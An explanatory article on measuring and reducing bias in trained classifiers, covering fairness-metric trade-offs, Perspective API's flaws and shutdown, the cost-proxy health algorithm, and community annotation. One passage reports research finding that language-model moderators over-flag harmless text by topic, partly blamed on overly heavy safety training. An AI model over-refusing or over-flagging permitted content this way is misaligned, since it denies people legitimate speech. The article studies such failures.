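# Human review and community participation for reducing bias in trained classifiers

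## What bias in a classifier is and how it is measured

A classifier is a trained computer model that assigns each input to a category. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, banks to predict which loan applicants will default, and news sites to hold back abusive comments. A classifier can make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, and people in the field usually call this unequal treatment bias. Developers try to prevent it by choosing their training data carefully, but they often succeed only in part. Some therefore bring in people from outside the development team to label examples, look for failures, audit the finished system, propose repairs, or help decide what the system should do. Judging whether this helps requires measuring bias, and there are several ways to do so, which can give conflicting results for the same classifier.

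### From labelled examples to a decision

To build a filter for online comments, for example, developers collect many past comments and ask annotators to mark each one as toxic or acceptable. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its output matches those labels as closely as it can. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, the model usually computes a score for each input, and a rule turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold.

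The best-known filter of this kind is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

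Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the site sets the threshold. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documents comment software with a default threshold of 0.8. A writer whose comment scores above 0.8 gets a warning and a chance to rephrase. If the new version still scores too high, the software keeps it off the page until a moderator reviews it.

Another publisher could choose 0.7 or 0.9, and each choice turns the same model into a different classifier. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also stops more harmless ones. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Jigsaw, warned that the threshold can also drastically change how biased a classifier appears. Suppose harmless comments that mention a certain religion score around 0.6, while other harmless comments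 score around 0.2. With the threshold at 0.8, nobody notices the difference. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter stops most harmless comments about that religion and almost no others.

Borkan and colleagues call this a score shift, and they proposed measures that detect it without setting a threshold. One of them is how often a random toxic comment from the rest of the data scores higher than a random harmless comment about the group. If the answer is well below 100%, many thresholds will wrongly flag harmless comments about the group. These measures are good for comparing models, but a publisher who wants to know how many people the filter will wrongly stop next week has to fix a threshold and count.

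### Counting the errors

Each comment then has one of four outcomes. A toxic comment that the filter flags is a true positive, and a toxic comment that gets through is a false negative. An acceptable comment that the filter flags is a false positive, and an acceptable comment that gets through is a true negative. A table of the number of comments with each outcome is called a confusion matrix.

Suppose two groups of users, A and B, have each posted 1,000 comments, and 300 of the comments in group A and 100 in group B are toxic. The base rate, which is the share of items that truly belong to the category, is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. The filter catches 240 toxic comments in group A and 80 in group B, and it wrongly flags 60 non-toxic comments in group A and 20 in group B.

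| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 240 | 80 |
| False negatives | 60 | 20 |
| False positives | 60 | 20 |
| True negatives | 640 | 880 |
| Base rate (toxic ÷ all comments) | 30% | 10% |
| True positive rate (caught ÷ toxic) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate (missed ÷ toxic) | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ acceptable) | 8.6% | 2.2% |
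| False positive share (wrong flags ÷ all comments) | 6% | 2% |

The last three rows divide the same wrong flags by different totals, so correct figures can make the filter look biased or unbiased. A moderator reviewing flagged comments finds that one flag in five is a mistake, whichever group the writer belongs to, and sees no sign of bias. But a member of group A who posts something harmless has an 8.6% chance of being wrongly flagged, nearly four times the chance for a member of group B.

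COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reexamined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both findings were correct. The recidivism rate in the data was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. When base rates differ this much, high-risk ratings that are right equally often for both groups tend to produce more false positives among non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate.

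### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The reason is short enough to derive in full. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FDR for the false discovery rate. Out of N comments, the filter correctly flags TPR × p × N and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. By definition, FDR is the wrong flags divided by all flags, so the wrong flags divided by the *correct* flags must equal FDR/(1 − FDR). Putting the two together gives

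[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = FDR / (1 − FDR)

and, after rearranging,

**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR**

Chouldechova published this relation in slightly different notation. It gives 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 8.6%, for group A and 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 2.2%, for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates.

Therefore, if two groups have different base rates, and the filter makes some correct and some wrong flags in each, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate cannot all be equal across the groups. Any two can be made equal, but the third will then differ. Suppose the publisher equalizes the false positive rates by raising group B's to 8.6%, which does not benefit anyone in group A. The filter then wrongly flags about 77 of B's 900 acceptable comments instead of 20. If it still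 catches 80 toxic comments, B's false discovery rate rises to about 49%, meaning that about half of the group B comments moderators see are acceptable.

A proof in *Classification* assumes only one imperfection, a false positive rate above zero. Without wrong flags, all three measures can match despite unequal base rates. For example, a filter that flags only a short list of unmistakable threats could catch 40% of toxic comments in both groups and flag no harmless ones. The comments it lets through would still differ, with about 20% of those from group A being toxic, against 6% from group B.

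Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that among comments with a score of 0.7, 70% are toxic in group A and 70% in group B. The average score of toxic comments should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of acceptable comments. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. A publisher that replaced its filter with a panel of moderators would face the same trade-off.

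*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that even perfectly calibrated scores generally give groups unequal false discovery rates (the share of flags that are wrong) once a threshold turns the scores into decisions. For example, if most flagged comments from one group score 0.95 and most from the other score 0.75, then about 5% of flags are wrong in the first group and 25% in the second, even though the scores are calibrated for both.

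Perspective's scores are not calibrated to real comment streams. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection, then after adjusting for the base rates in the example, it would mean about 50% in group A and about 21% in group B.

### What does not follow

A better classifier can improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Suppose the developers improve the filter so that it catches as many toxic comments as before with half the wrong flags, 30 in group A and 10 in group B. The false discovery rate falls to 11% in both groups. The false positive rates fall to 4.3% and 1.1%, and the gap between them shrinks from 6.3 percentage points to 3.2. By the theorem, some gap must remain while the other measures stay equal across the groups, but the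 theorem doesn't determine how large it must be.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that people rarely need exact equality in practice. If a publisher will accept differences of up to 5 percentage points, many combinations of error rates satisfy all three demands together, provided the base rates are within about 20 points of each other. Better predictions allow more such combinations. The improved filter above would meet the demands within this tolerance, but the original would not.

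In tests on real data from Ukrainian school-leavers, they could nearly always find a selection of students that met the three demands for mathematics, where the outcome's base rate was 40% in rural areas and 28% in towns. For German, where the base rates were 27% and 9%, they found none. The search used the true outcomes, which no classifier in use has, so it can prove that a fair selection exists but not that anyone could train a model to make it. An allowed gap of 5 points is also generous when the rates are small. A filter that wrongly stops 1% of one group's harmless comments and 6% of the other's would pass.

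Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined seven common measures and found 12 combinations that can hold exactly and can't be extended with another measure. None has more than three measures, so somebody still has to choose which measures to satisfy. The argument against requiring equal error rates is that, when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor usually won't have them, so enforcing them makes the classifier worse for someone. The reply in *Classification* is that unequal error rates show who bears the burden of the mistakes, and that publishing them gives developers a reason to collect better data. That seems a good reason to measure and report the gap, but a weaker reason to close it by making the filter worse for group B.

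All of these measures also assume that the labels are correct, which Borkan and colleagues admit is not always true. Suppose annotators wrongly marked 60 of group A's harmless comments as toxic, and the filter, trained on similar labels, flags 48 of them. The measured false discovery rate is still 20%, but 108 of the 300 flags, or 36%, are actually wrong. Nothing in the confusion matrix would show this.

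### Residual bias and where outsiders come in

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, reviewed 341 publications on methods developers can use to reduce bias. They sorted the methods by when they act: some change the training data, others the training procedure, and others the finished model. Residual bias is the unequal treatment of groups that remains in a trained classifier after developers have curated or corrected its data. If training on a better-balanced set of comments lowered group A's false positive rate from 15% to 8.6%, the remaining gap between A's rate and B's 2.2% is residual bias. Unequal base rates explain why some gap persists but, as the improved filter showed, don't justify its size.

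A claim that a classifier has no residual bias is only as reliable as the test behind it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Dixon, Li and colleagues, defines unintended bias relative to a particular test set and a chosen set of input features. Jigsaw's early evaluations found that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, which a test set without similar sentences would not have revealed. Small test sets can also mislead because of random error. With 100 comments per group instead of 1,000, the example would have 6 wrong flags against 2, a difference that could be due to chance. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also distinguishes systematic distortion from random error, and states that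 zero risk of bias is not achievable.

People outside the development team can help address residual bias in several ways. They can label the comments the filter learns from, which is where disputes over what counts as toxic begin. They can try to make the trained filter fail on difficult comments, and developers can then retrain it on those failures and return it for another round. Auditors can test a released filter group by group without the developer's help, and some contests invite outsiders to submit fixes along with the faults they find. Outsiders can also help decide whether there should be a filter, what it is for, and which measure of fairness it has to meet. Amsterdam faced that last choice when it tried to build a fair welfare check. Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity in whatever replaces Perspective, and their disagreements to be recorded.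 Schwartz and colleagues count participation and testing among the useful practices, but warn that each has its own pitfalls.

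## Why curated training data can still produce a biased classifier

Developers who curate training data check the labels, delete spam and abuse, and try to collect enough examples from every group. This improves the examples, but the labels may still measure the wrong thing or correlate with other features of the examples. Many different models can fit the same data, so the one that training produces depends a good deal on chance. The cleaning can also introduce bias.

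### A label that measures the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that one widely used product gave Black patients the same scores as White patients who were considerably less sick. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

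Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input. Yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

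The bias came from the label. The developers used each patient's cost in the following year, which insurance claims record for everyone, as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for medical need. Cost usually follows need, because sicker people receive more care. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder for some people to get to appointments, and that mistrust and discrimination reduce the care that others receive. Whatever the reason, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of Black patients.

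Testing the model against its own label reveals none of this. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) observes that a model can satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the model would also have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable, well-measured record of how much care people use.

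Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, and it measures the size of the disparity, though it is easy to misread as something a retrained model achieved. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black with cost as the label and 26.7% Black with the number of active chronic conditions as the label.

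The new models differed much less in how well they predicted, and each did better on what its label measured. The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending and 10.5% of active chronic conditions, compared with 12.1% and 14.8% for the health model. The manufacturer had a reason to choose cost, since saving money is part of the program's purpose. The health model better suits a hospital that mainly wants to reach the sickest patients. Collecting more patient records wouldn't settle which aim should come first.

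A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only diagnosed illness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that barriers to care leave some groups underdiagnosed. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the count understates their need, and the real disparity is larger than the measured one.

Doctors made many of the enrollment decisions but barely corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

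The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

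Analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code for such predictors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) gave this task to 11 models, using a modified copy of Obermeyer's synthetic patient data as one of three test cases. They tested whether the models would account for the help that enrolled patients got from the program, which may have changed their later costs. Those patients' records don't show what would have happened without the program, so a simple remedy is to train only on patients who never enrolled. The study didn't test whether the models would flag the related mistake of using cost as a stand-in for need.

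Given only a general description of the task and the data, six models tested in August 2026 never applied this or any other accepted remedy in 180 healthcare responses. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, applied one in 3 of 150 responses. In another 60 responses, the newer models described the problem but wrote code that did not address it. When the prompt explained how enrollment affects costs and how the health system would use the predictions, the newer models' success rate rose to 99%.

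Fewer than 1% of the patient records involved enrollment, so the mistake might not change this predictor much. Zhang and Coston cite a more worrying result from a study by Anthropic, in which experimenters randomly instructed AI agents to favor one outcome measure or another. Of the expert analysts working with these agents, 92% chose the measure their agent favored. If that holds outside the experiment, analysts will often accept a poor proxy suggested by a language model.

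### Words that go along with the label

A classifier can also be biased when every label is correct. Dixon and colleagues traced the high toxicity score that Jigsaw's classifier gave "I am a gay man" to their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of comments overall.

About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training comments were similar, these two figures imply that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). This could happen even if the annotators labeled every comment correctly, because people used the word to insult each other. A model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reported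 an example of the same fault, in which toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic.

The obvious remedy is to add harmless examples. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words, enough to bring each word's share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the data. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead. They trained each version ten times.

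To test the models, the team inserted identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose slightly to 77.72 with the random ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The remedy worked because of which examples the team added rather than how many, but it removed only about 29% of the measured disparity.

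The rest may have survived partly because an encyclopedia doesn't use these words the way people in a discussion do. Dixon and colleagues would have preferred harmless comments with these words from the discussion pages, but the scarcity of such comments had caused the problem. The method also depends on a list of terms that the team chose by hand, so it doesn't help a group whose dialect or slang attracts false flags unless somebody knows which words to add. Borkan and colleagues list other possible sources of this kind of bias, including who uses the site, the annotators' prejudices, and how developers select comments for labelling.

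Those experiments used small networks that developers trained for one task. A publisher can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a comment is toxic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that such models' false alarms cluster by topic, with the strongest association for politics. More advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, had stronger topic stereotypes. The study suggests that a skewed mix of topics in the training text and safety training that penalizes some themes too heavily are likely contributors. If a model associates toxicity with a topic rather than with particular words, balancing a list of words won't remove the bias.

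*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) describes a way to choose among 56 language models for flagging toxic comments. Its test set has 1,000 comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention White people, and a model counts as fairer the closer it comes to flagging equal shares of both. That standard makes sense only if equal shares of both are toxic. If the shares differ, it will favor a model that makes extra mistakes on comments about one of the groups.

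### Cues that nobody labelled

Dixon and colleagues knew which words to count, but the details that matter in photographs are harder to list. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examines two public image collections: COCO, whose labels name the objects in a picture, and imSitu, whose labels name what somebody is doing. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men. Models trained on it predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

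Wang and colleagues measured how well a photo's labels predict the gender of the person in it. They trained separate models, called "attackers", to predict whether a photo shows a man or a woman without using the photo itself. One attacker received only the correct labels, and another received only the output of a classifier trained on the collection. The photos showed equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

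A classifier's mistakes should make gender harder to guess from its output. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the classifier. If the attacker guessed gender better from the classifier's output than from these noisy labels, the classifier was adding gender information of its own. They call the difference in the attacker's performance bias amplification.

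They then removed photos until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women, and repeated the experiment.

| Attacker's success rate | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| From labels with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| From the classifier's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
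| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

After balancing, the labels were almost useless for predicting gender, but the classifier's output still predicted it, and amplification didn't fall. Wang and colleagues think the classifiers relied on things in the photos that nobody had labelled. Suppose the collection has as many photos of men cooking as of women cooking, and children appear in many of them. The classifier may learn that a child in the picture suggests cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, it will then label too many women as cooking. Developers can balance a collection only for things that have been labelled, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

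Another of their tests supports this explanation. They blacked out the whole rectangle around each person in COCO, and the attacker still guessed correctly 64% of the time, so the information must have come largely from the surroundings.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the amplification figures. The attacker saw the classifier's outputs as raw scores but the dataset's labels only as yes or no, and the extra detail in the scores may explain part of the difference. An attacker can also guess gender from a classifier's output even if the classifier makes no more errors for women than for men. Balancing COCO did reduce the attacker's success with the classifier's output, from 70.5% to 63.2%. But it also shrank the training set from 22,826 photos to 6,156, and the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many objects it finds with how often it is right, fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

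Changing the training method worked better. Wang and colleagues added a critic, a small network trained to predict the person's gender from the classifier's internal calculations, and trained the classifier to make those predictions fail. Amplification fell to 4.6 points in COCO and 6.6 in imSitu, while F1 fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. But the method removes one attribute at a time and requires labels for it, so it won't address disability or age if the team hasn't thought of them as a problem.

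### Many models with the same test score

Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same data and method can produce different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can still behave very differently on data from other sources, or for particular groups.

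The example filter for groups A and B wrongly flags 60 harmless comments in one group and 20 in the other. Another training run might produce a filter that wrongly flags 40 in each. Both wrongly flag 80 comments in total, so if they also miss the same number of toxic comments, they have the same overall accuracy. But the gap between the groups' false positive rates is 6.3 percentage points with the first filter and 1.3 with the second. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

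D'Amour and colleagues found a real case in BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They trained it from scratch five times, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models did about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model scored "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. A model's accuracy gave little indication of where it would fall in that range.

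Their evidence on skin conditions is weaker. They trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and compared the copies' accuracy for each skin type. For one of the darker types, with 798 test images, accuracy varied between copies more than sampling error would easily explain (p = 0.03), but it did not for the other three types they tested. With four tests, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in nine, and they call the finding exploratory.

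Larger models with more training data don't necessarily avoid the problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier and 30 copies of a larger one that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images. On ordinary photos, the standard deviation in accuracy among copies of either model was about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, it was 2.4 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger, but on low-contrast photos it was 0.8 for the smaller and 1.9 for the larger.

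When many models fit the training data equally well, some of them may treat groups more equally without being less accurate. This is more encouraging than the identity-term problem, in which a model loses accuracy on similar data if it ignores a word that predicts the label in the training data. But to find one of these fairer models, the developer needs a test that measures results separately for each group, and someone has to decide which groups to include.

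### Filters that delete some groups' text

Developers of language models often curate training data by deleting offensive or low-quality text. They automate this because they have far too much text to read. The simplest tool is a blocklist, which deletes any text that contains a listed word. In the Wikipedia data, a blocklist that included "gay" would have deleted every comment containing the word, including the roughly 42% that were harmless, and left the model with no examples of harmless use. A quality filter that favors text resembling edited prose would similarly tend to discard text written in informal dialects.

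A classifier can do the deleting instead, but its errors can remove harmless comments and leave toxic ones. Suppose developers clean the comments of groups A and B with the original example filter, then check the remaining text with the same filter. The filter flags nothing, so the collection looks clean, but it still contains 80 toxic comments and has lost 80 harmless ones, 60 of them from group A.

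Something like this has happened with Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study it. They classed 18 as critiques and sorted the other 223 by use.

| What researchers used Perspective for | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other toxicity classifiers | 83 |
| Testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |

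Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, and Cohere has described a related process. The tool too often flags harmless text that is in African-American English, concerns LGBTQIA+ people, or contains reclaimed slurs. Filtering with it therefore removes a disproportionate amount of such text, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting language models understand these communities less well. Researchers then often used Perspective to measure those models' toxicity. Some also used its scores as training labels for new toxicity classifiers, then tested them against Perspective's scores, so a classifier that had copied Perspective's mistakes would do well. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* warns that labels produced partly by machine are especially likely to reinforce spurious biases.

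Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time without notice and didn't give the versions numbers that researchers could cite. When one team rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. A company that compared its new model's score with an older model's published score could have reported progress that came entirely from the update.

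Jigsaw's Perspective classifier gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Annotators differ in what they consider toxic, and Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. Outsiders can therefore measure such gaps but can't tell whether they come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rerun these measurements. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers at least have a fixed record. They find no adequate replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so reproduces Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI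 may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users define what to flag, which is more flexible but leaves the decision to whoever writes the prompt.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge limits to their case against Perspective. They didn't measure how much filtering with Perspective harmed any language model, and their argument about circular testing rests on qualitative evidence. Much of what they criticize is visible only because Jigsaw published more than its competitors, whose tools may be worse. Perspective also detected real-world hate speech better than academic classifiers did, although it still did poorly.

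### What more data can fix

More data helps most where a group has too few examples of the right kind. Dixon's team improved its classifier by adding encyclopedia text that enlarged the training set by less than 4%. Harmless comments written by members of the affected groups would probably have helped more. Additional test data is just as valuable for choosing among equally accurate models. The skin study had only 109 images for one skin type, too few to tell whether the ten copies of the model performed differently on it.

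Adding more data from the same sources does little about unlabelled cues, because the new photos will show the same children in the same kitchens. Careful selection may do more than volume. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a well-chosen subset can reduce bias from the dataset, but somebody still has to notice what the photos have in common. A biased filter needs a different remedy, because its users have to recover the text it wrongly deleted and test the result with something other than the filter.

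More data does not fix a label that is a poor proxy for what developers want to predict. The bias in the health software also appeared in its manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* proposes a test of whether a model predicts what its developers intended, and argues that developers should rethink the problem itself if the model fails, even if it has passed every fairness check. The health software's developers had to choose a different label, and did so after outsiders compared the software's scores with patients' actual health.

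Toxicity labels have a similar weakness. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to annotators let them apply the label if *either* was true. It is also doubtful that rude comments drive people away, since one experiment found that people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Labelling more comments under the same instructions would repeat the mismatch. Correcting it requires deciding what the label should mean, and then who is in a position to apply it.

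## Who supplies the labels

A toxicity filter learns the standards of the people who label its training data. Suppose a gay man greets his friends online with a slur that many gay people have reclaimed. A group of gay annotators might label the comment acceptable, while a group of straight annotators might label it toxic. If the same group labels both the training data and the test data, the test won't reveal this disagreement.

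Annotators' views of a group can also influence the classifier. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) compared people's stated stereotypes about eight social groups with the labels they gave to posts about those groups. It suggests that inexperienced annotators may overlook attacks on groups they consider incompetent, and that classifiers trained on such labels learn the stereotypes.

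### Dialect, attitudes and identity

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's dialect, fewer called it offensive.

In a follow-up study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues also asked annotators about their beliefs. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic. A filter trained on their labels could therefore block harmless posts by Black people and let through attacks on them.

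*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective's definition of toxicity to compare pools of African American and LGBTQ+ annotators with a control pool. The African American and LGBTQ+ pools labelled comments about their own communities differently. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments significantly more offensive than any other racial group did. People over 60 also gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, while education made no significant difference.

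### Asking the people a post is about

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) measured how often in-group annotators, who belong to the group a text is about, disagree with out-group annotators, and whether it matters whose labels a classifier learns from.

The team started with 2,520 short statements from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written text about minorities. The statements were about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Because context can change whether a remark is hostile, the team had GPT-4o write a hostile and a benign Reddit-style conversation around each statement. In-group annotators judged 4,302 of these conversations realistic, which made 6,822 posts with the original statements.

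The team recruited 828 annotators living in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated how toxic each post was to the group on a scale from 1 to 5, which produced about 40,000 ratings. The team counted scores above 3 as toxic.

The in-group and out-group disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues use "missed harm" for posts that only the in-group finds toxic, and "amplified harm" for posts that only the out-group finds toxic. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common in posts about Asian people, and the two kinds were more evenly split in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. A developer who has only out-group labels therefore can't correct them by making the filter stricter or more lenient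 for all groups.

Suvarna and colleagues then treated the in-group's labels as correct and tested existing tools on 669 of the posts. Perspective was right on 58.6%, OpenAI's moderation service on 63.6% and Llama Guard on 68.7%. The best general-purpose model they tried, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 69.7%. These results are poor, since about 40% of the posts in the collection were toxic and a filter that flagged nothing would have scored around 60%.

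On this test, the dedicated tools failed mostly by missing harmful posts, not by flagging too much as the out-group annotators tended to do. Perspective's F1 score was 20.6 out of 100, which, together with its accuracy, implies that it caught only about 13% of the toxic posts. Toxigen focuses on hostility without obvious abuse, which a filter sensitive to insults is likely to miss.

The researchers next retrained an open language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, three times on the other 6,153 posts, using different labels each time.

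| Labels used for retraining | Accuracy against in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups together | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Retraining on in-group labels raised accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 8.0 points for out-group labels alone. That difference is about 19 of the 669 test posts, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the advantage over out-group labels is only suggestive. In-group labels beat the combined labels by just two posts, a negligible difference.

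The test also favored the in-group labels, because it treated in-group annotators' answers as correct. The out-group annotators matched the in-group on 72.5% of the posts, so the model trained on their labels did about as well as those annotators. This supports using in-group labels to *test* a filter more strongly than it supports requiring them throughout training, because nobody would have seen the disagreement if out-group annotators had labelled the test posts.

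The retrained model improved for all eight groups, by between 4.8 points for posts about Jewish people and 18.2 points for posts about LGBTQ+ people. It was right on 85.0% of posts about women but only 67.6% of posts about Latino people. Its average F1 score on three other collections also rose, from 64.7 to 68.0. One of those collections tests compliance with Facebook's rules, and another is Toxigen, which doesn't match annotators to target groups. The higher average therefore suggests that the model classifies toxicity better in general, but not necessarily that it better reflects the views of the people targeted.

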